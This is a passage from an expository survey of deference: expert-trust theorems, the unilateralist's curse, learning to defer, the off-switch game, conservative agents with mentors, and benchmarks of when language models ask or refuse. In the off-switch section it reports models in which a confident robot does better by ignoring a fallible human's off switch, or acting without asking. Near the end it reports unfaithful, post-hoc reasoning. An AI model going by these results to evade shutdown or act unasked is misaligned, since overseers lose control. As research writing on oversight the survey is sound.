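The agent here trusts the expert about every proposition in the required way. But the expert will take the bet whatever happens, so the agent learns nothing from his taking it, and the agent expects the bet to lose.

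### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues count a measure as reasonable if anyone who uses it expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular number.

A better score on one measure of accuracy is not enough to justify letting an adviser decide. If someone thinks rain is 20% likely, and knows that a forecaster will say 100% if it is going to rain and 40% if it isn't, her own expected squared error is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.128, so the forecaster is better by that measure. But if she lets the forecaster decide whether to take a bet that gains 7 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't, she expects to lose 1. The bet is worth taking at any credence above 0.3, so the forecaster will always take it,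 while she would decline it on her own estimate. A measure that depended mainly on which side of 0.3 an estimate fell would favour hers. The forecaster's numbers come from an example that Dorst and colleagues credit to Richard Pettigrew.

Some philosophers think squared error is the only correct measure of accuracy. If they are right, a person can expect an expert to be more accurate than she is and still have good reason not to let the expert decide.

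The equivalence between Total Trust and Value also depends on there being finitely many possibilities. Weatherson shows this with a coin that is flipped until it lands tails. For each whole number n, option n pays 2ⁿ if there are more than n flips and nothing otherwise, so every option is worth 1 on average. If there are going to be three flips, the expert learns only that there will be at least three, and so on for other numbers. Option 3 is then as good as any other, but it pays nothing because there are only three flips. An expert who always chooses this way always gets nothing, so Value fails although Total Trust holds. The payoffs have no upper limit, which is a familiar source of paradoxes, but Weatherson also gives an example with limited payoffs in which Value holds and Total Trust fails.

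### Experts on some questions only

Dorst and colleagues also define deference on a single question, because hardly anyone wants a weather forecaster to decide unrelated matters, such as whether to throw out old bananas. A person defers to the forecaster about rain if she would let the forecaster make any decision whose outcome depends only on whether it rains.

If an expert has no doubts about being the expert, deferring to her on every question means satisfying Reflection, but deferring to her on a single question does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain a quarter of the time, 60% half the time and 0% the rest of the time. Her 100% and 0% forecasts are always right, but it rains on only half the days when she says 60%. A listener who knows this should not adopt the 60% forecast as her own probability. The listener should still let the forecaster decide if the alternative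 is to decide without hearing the forecast.

For example, a bet that gains 9 if it rains and loses 11 if it doesn't is worth taking at any credence in rain above 0.55. Without a forecast, the listener's credence is 0.5, so she declines. If she lets the forecaster decide, the forecaster takes the bet at forecasts of 100% and 60%, for an average gain of 9/4 − 1/2 = 1.75. If she hears the forecast and decides for herself, she takes the bet only at 100%, for an average gain of 2.25. She does better, despite knowing less about the weather than the forecaster, because she knows that the bet loses on average when the forecast is 60%.

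Dorst and colleagues prove that anyone willing to delegate every decision about a question to an expert must totally trust that expert on it. They conjecture that the converse also holds.

### Two experts who may disagree

A person with two good forecasters might want to treat both as experts. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, lists what this would seem to involve:

- If she learns only Al's forecast of rain, she adopts it.
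- If she learns only Bert's forecast, she adopts that.
- If she learns both, she takes a weighted average with fixed weights.
- She is not certain beforehand that they will agree.

He proves that no coherent credences meet all four conditions. In his example, the agent's friend has seen both forecasts and tells her that each mentioned 1/3, but can't remember whether that was the chance of rain or of a dry day. So each forecast gives rain a chance of either 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose Al's is 1/3. If Bert's is also 1/3, the agent's credence in rain should be 1/3, and if Bert's is 2/3, it should be higher. If she hears only Al's forecast and thinks there is any chance that Bert's is 2/3, her credence must be above 1/3. So she can adopt Al's forecast only if she is certain that Bert's is the same.

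The general proof is short. Call the forecasts A and B and their weights α and β, which add up to 1. Given that Al's forecast is a, the conditions imply

a = αa + β × E(B | A = a), so E(B | A = a) = a.

She must expect Bert's forecast to equal Al's, and by the same argument she must expect Al's to equal Bert's. This makes the averages of AB, A² and B² all equal, so the average of (A − B)² is zero, and the two forecasts can never differ.

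Richard Bradley proved the same result independently. Statisticians had come close to it in 1995, when DeGroot, Mortera and several co-authors found in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* that linear pooling cannot give every expert a positive weight. They defined an expert as someone who shares your outlook but knows more, so that you would adopt her opinion if you heard it.

Snow Zhang's *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement* shows that the conflict arises even without fixed weights, for any finite number of experts. The paper replaces the weighted average with a much looser requirement called Compromise, under which the listener's credence must lie strictly between the highest and lowest forecasts unless the experts all agree, in which case she adopts their shared forecast. So someone who defers to herself and to an equally good colleague, and who plans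 to move towards the colleague whenever they disagree, must be confident in advance that they will never disagree.

Weatherson found that this result requires the forecasts to have only finitely many possible values, and Gallow's example shows why that matters. The argument starts with the lowest possible forecast, where the other expert can only agree or go higher, then moves up to the next lowest, and so on. If forecasts can come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no lowest one to start from.

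In his counterexample, two experts forecast whether the sum of three independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, is positive. A coin toss decides which expert knows the first number and which knows the sum of the first two. The listener can adopt either expert's credence if she hears it alone. If she hears both, she has to guess who knows more, and the expert with the more extreme credence is usually better informed. If one expert is at 75% and the other at 90%, the second has an 86% chance of being the one who knows more, so her credence should be 88%. The weight she gives each expert changes with their forecasts, so Gallow's theorem does not apply.

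Weatherson argues that the infinite case is relevant even though real people have finite minds, because an infinite model can be the better simplification. Similarly, it is simpler to model someone as thinking about a circle than about a thousand-sided polygon.

Gallow would give up deferring to both forecasters individually. The table shows two credence distributions he suggests for his example, and the credences that would be right if Al and Bert had independent evidence and the prior probability of rain were 50%.

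| Credence in rain after hearing | Defer to neither alone | Al overrules Bert | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that Al says 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only that Bert says 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both say 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Al says 2/3 and Bert says 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the listener defers to each forecaster individually, allows for disagreement and splits the difference when they disagree. The theorem doesn't apply to her because when they agree, she becomes more confident than either of them. Gallow finds it implausible to depart from a forecast that both experts share. This objection is reasonable for Al and Bert, who discuss their forecasts before settling on them, but not for experts with separate evidence. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that the right response to a pair of experts depends on how they are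 related.

The choice affects whether the agent should delegate. Suppose the forecasts are about whether the project is sound, the agent starts with a credence of 0.5, and approving breaks even at 0.6. In the first column, the agent shouldn't let Al decide, because a forecast of 2/3 from him raises its credence only to 0.58. In the other two columns it should, if the alternative is to decide without hearing anyone. This illustrates an oddity that Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, see in Gallow's conditions: the features of one expert settle whether we can trust the other.

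### When anyone can act alone

Al and Bert only give forecasts, and someone else decides. Delegating to several people is riskier if each can act without the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and it took only one who thought the rabbits would do little harm.

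In their model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of a project, with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1. A single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens even though none of them is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic estimate decides the matter. The more estimates there are, the further the highest one is likely to be above the true value.

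A veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome. The table compares four rules for five agents under the same assumptions.

| Rule | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can act | 58% | 99.99% |
| One of them, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
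| Each has a veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Even an arbitrary choice of decision-maker reduces the harm. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide, though they doubt people would adopt this rule. They prefer existing laws and customs where these discourage acting alone, or a majority vote. In 1974, biologists similarly agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. A conference at Asilomar the next year led to guidelines.

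If the agents can't communicate, each can set a higher threshold for acting. An agent's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, which means everyone else's estimate of the project was lower. Suppose there are two agents, and the values of projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their best policy is to act only on estimates above 0.54. An agent with an estimate of 0.3 would, on its own, expect the project to be worth 0.15, since high estimates are partly luck. But if the other agent is also holding back, the expected value falls to about −0.1. With four agents, the best threshold rises to 1.

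Bostrom and colleagues call their general recommendation the principle of conformity and summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought." People acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias, but they need not change their minds about the project.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who defied everyone else. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. The other officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether universal conformity would have improved history. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. They also think that earlier societies may have discouraged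 independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse helped offset this.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that those pressures remain, since people still go along with their friends and institutions still punish dissenters. On this view, a general rule of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere and add little in areas such as weapons technology, where people already understand the dangers. The essay supports this with a list of admirable dissenters, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Neither this list nor the example of Austin's rabbits can settle the question, because nobody has counted the failures on the same basis.

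One reader's comment on the essay raises a stronger objection to the Ellsberg example. The model assumes that everyone aims to serve the common good, but many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak would do harm.

The model supports part of the objection, since people can be too cautious. If each of the five agents refuses to act until its estimate is above 2, a project worth +1 goes ahead only 58% of the time, and more caution would reduce that further. Adopting one another's opinions would also undermine the best remedy, majority voting, which outperforms a single decision-maker only because the five estimates are independent. If four of the agents adopt the fifth's opinion before they vote, a project worth −1 goes ahead 16% of the time, just as it would with a single decision-maker.

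## How do artificial agents decide whether to act or ask?

People who build artificial agents also have to decide when an agent should hand a decision to someone else, and they can build in a rule for this. The oldest such rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. His rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a penalty of d to refusing to answer, and the machine should refuse whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − d. If the penalty for refusing is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

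Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for refusing, as though whoever took over did equally well on every case. David Madras and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced learning to defer. Their system learns from the human's past decisions as well as the correct answers, and hands over the cases where the human is likely to do better. If it is 80% sure of a diagnosis, it should keep the case if the doctor gets such cases right 70% of the time, but hand it over if the doctor gets 95% of them right.

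Both rules need accurate confidence, which is harder to get when a task has many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can have accurate confidence in every step and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole task has a 36% chance if the errors are independent, but a 95% chance if they always occur together. In experiments with four language models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

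### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that wants whatever a certain human wants, but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with switching off worth 0. A human who knows U and makes no mistakes lets the robot act only if U is positive. Therefore

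E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. In the project example, the gain from waiting equals the value of perfect information. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result is exactly analogous to the theorem that free information can't hurt.

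If the human can err, the robot may do better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 100, she approves 73% of sound projects and 18% of unsound ones.

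| Robot's credence that the project is sound | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for the human who errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 70 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 90 | 63 |

The less confident robot should still wait, but the more confident one should act, even though it is still uncertain. So some uncertainty is not enough to ensure that a robot lets the human switch it off. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), however, uncertainty is necessary for this if the human is not fully rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot would consult the human so often that it would be of little use.

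The human may also lack information that the robot has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code is for, but only the human knows which version she has. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

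| Human's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing from its proposal. She should refuse if she has the old version, where running the code averages −1, and approve if she has the new one, where it averages +2. Always waiting therefore averages 1 overall. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running old code immediately and asking only about new code. The best policy therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing.

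Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision without loss. But giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can counterintuitively make the assistant defer less under the best policy, and so can letting the two exchange short messages. More information never lowers their expected payoff, so a designer may have to choose between a higher expected payoff and an assistant that defers more.

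None of these models includes the burden that asking places on the human's attention. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave that the original result depends on this omission.

### A committee of pessimists with a mentor

The closest thing to a formal procedure for an agent with internal advisers is the design in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The advisers are models of the world. Each one predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent revises its credences in the models by Bayes' rule, and at each step it does the following:

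1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined credence exceeds a threshold β.
2. It values every plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and finds the plan with the highest such value. Cohen and Hutter call this the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world model at random, with chances equal to its credences, and draws a guess about the mentor's behaviour in the same way. It then works out how much reward the mentor would get if both were correct.
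4. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Suppose there are four models and two plans.

| Model | Credence | Reward from the bold plan | Reward from the careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.4 |
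| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

If β is 0.9, the agent considers only models 1 and 2 and prefers the bold plan, whose worst case is 0.8. If β is 0.95, it also considers model 3 and prefers the careful plan, whose worst case is 0.4. If β is 0.99, it considers all four models, both plans have a worst case of 0, and the mentor decides. This rule is maximin expected utility, except that β limits which advisers the agent considers, and the agent defers to the mentor when every plan has a worst case of 0.

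The agent also consults the mentor when she seems likely to do much better. Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent estimates in step 3 that the mentor would get 0.7, which is 0.3 more than the careful plan's worst case. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15% chance of handing over to her.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of handing over falls to zero. Their safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that the agent's models are complex enough to detect, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

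1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

Here w is the agent's initial credence in the true model of the world. The proof uses a copy of that model in which all reward stops forever once the event occurs, and c is the agent's initial credence in the copy divided by w. Until the event occurs, the true model and its copy make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative credence. If β is high enough, the copy always stays on the committee and gives a value of 0 to any action that would trigger the event. The agent then picks another action or hands over to the mentor.

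The designers don't have to describe or even foresee the catastrophes they want the agent to avoid. But the agent can't tell a catastrophe from a harmless novelty, so it avoids anything new until the mentor has tried it. The required β can also be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent's credence in the true model rises.

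The proofs assume that the true model is on the agent's list. A list long enough to make that assumption safe would make the calculations intractable. It is also unknown how long the agent would take to match its mentor.

Without assumptions like these, an agent may never be able to stop asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent either keeps consulting its mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 steps safely. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes can be catastrophic, and it asks less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim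 and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents whose mistakes can permanently change their situation, provided they can apply what they learn to similar situations.

### Many agents and one busy human

People now often run several AI agents at once, and the agents compete for their attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that each lack one fact. An agent can search the records for the fact, ask the human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact.

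For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when it should ask. The other determines when it should stop searching while it waits for the answer. After asking, another search is worthwhile if

q × (η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of the human's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the human is available in any period, and c is the cost of a search.

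In one example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the fact, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. A search costs 0.1, an answer and a period of delay cost 1 each, and the human is available half the time. Once the agent has asked, it should stop searching after five failures. It should ask immediately if interrupting the human costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

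An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the human can answer while it works. An idle agent would waste time waiting, so it may as well search for the answer first. An agent that asks often is therefore not necessarily a poor one.

With several agents, no fixed ranking of their questions is always right. Suppose the human can answer one question per period. Question A is urgent, but its agent can probably find the answer in the records. Question B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't in the records. If these are the only two questions, the human should answer A first. If there is also a question C that only she can answer, she should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the meantime, so she can answer C next.

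Finding the best policy for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the resulting policy's loss was on average 0.07% higher than the best policy's and 18–31% lower than that of three common rules. But the method requires the probability that each search will succeed, and it assumes that the human's answers are always correct.

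### When do language models ask?

Wang and colleagues work out when agents should ask, and *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures when they actually do. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a user's instruction and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

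Pochampally asked ten models to judge whether to go ahead with proposed actions in a set of scenarios. All of them were less willing to take an irreversible action than a reversible one, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them the proposed action. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging. The largest drop was from 47.5% to 4.2%.

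The two settings differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show why the models asked less. The three models that Pochampally tested could follow rules about asking, and were at least 97% accurate when a written policy settled whether to ask. The unclear cases are also hard for people. Three computer science students labelled all 156 scenarios and agreed unanimously on only 79.

An agent also has to ask about the right things. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark called Ask2Decide, with 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. Someone called the operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. The researchers score each missing fact by its regret:

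regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret is therefore the loss the agent still risks if it chooses the safest plan without asking. Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities.

A fact can greatly affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so this price has a regret of zero. The price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093. Many important facts have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan.

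Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator based on 79 sessions with human participants. When the models had to ask for missing facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. One model asked almost no questions. The other three showed only a weak preference for useful questions, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the paired facts that didn't. This preference disappeared on the larger tasks, even though the strongest model asked roughly 11 questions per task.

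A model may also have to decide how to combine other people's preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models the ratings of two users who had to pick one of five options together. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating was different from the one with the highest minimum rating. For example, a restaurant rated 10 and 4 has a higher total than one rated 6 and 6, but a lower minimum.

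The experiment produced 18,000 responses across all the cases. The table shows how often the models chose an option in the main cases.

| What the users said about combining their ratings | Share of responses that chose an option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93–98% |
| The model should not decide how to trade them off | 0–0.1% |
| The model may decide | 100% |

When the users kept the decision, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. They had been told to consult the users if reasonable approaches disagreed, so this mainly shows that they follow such instructions. When nobody mentioned the choice of approach, the models usually made it themselves. The three models also differed in which kind of option they favoured, although all of them could apply either approach perfectly when told to. If users let a model choose the approach,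 the result therefore depends partly on which model they use.

### Do reasoning models argue with themselves?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and it often reads like an argument. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models reason well partly because they simulate a debate between different perspectives. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models. They then used another language model to count signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements. After adjusting for length, the share of responses containing question-and-answer sequences was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart.

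Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning by altering the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They amplified a feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the signs of conversation increased too. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational features also raised accuracy, by about 4 points more than amplifying other features.

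They also trained small models on the puzzles. A model rewarded only for correct answers and the right format began to question and disagree with itself more. Models first trained on written dialogues then learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, one dialogue-trained model solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for its monologue-trained counterpart. In another pair, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

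This is good evidence that a conversational style can help small models with such puzzles. It is weaker evidence that a debate between internal advisers explains how well large models reason, partly because the amplification experiment used only the smaller model. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its results much more often, which might help without any debate. Suppressing the feature made the text less conversational but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model's normal amount of conversation seems to have contributed little. Kim and colleagues write that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal". *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, two of whom also worked on the study, makes the stronger claim that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1.

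Other researchers looked for distinct roles inside the models and found little sign of them. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity for eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier. These patterns predicted whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than random patterns did. Strengthening or weakening particular roles at particular stages made three models slightly more accurate, but cut a fourth model's accuracy from 53% to 38.5%.

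A model's written reasoning may also come after its decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for answers to questions. The altered models often introduced a false premise early and then argued coherently to the wrong conclusion.

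*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines how four models decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. When the researchers kept the first fifth of a model's reasoning and generated eight responses from that point, the decision was nearly always the same. Reasoning didn't make any of the models consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

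According to the paper, an early decision is not always a fault, because some requests are clear enough to settle at once. An arithmetic puzzle, however, usually requires a model to try several combinations before it finds one that works. Written reasoning may therefore help a model solve a puzzle but have little effect on whether it acts, asks or refuses.
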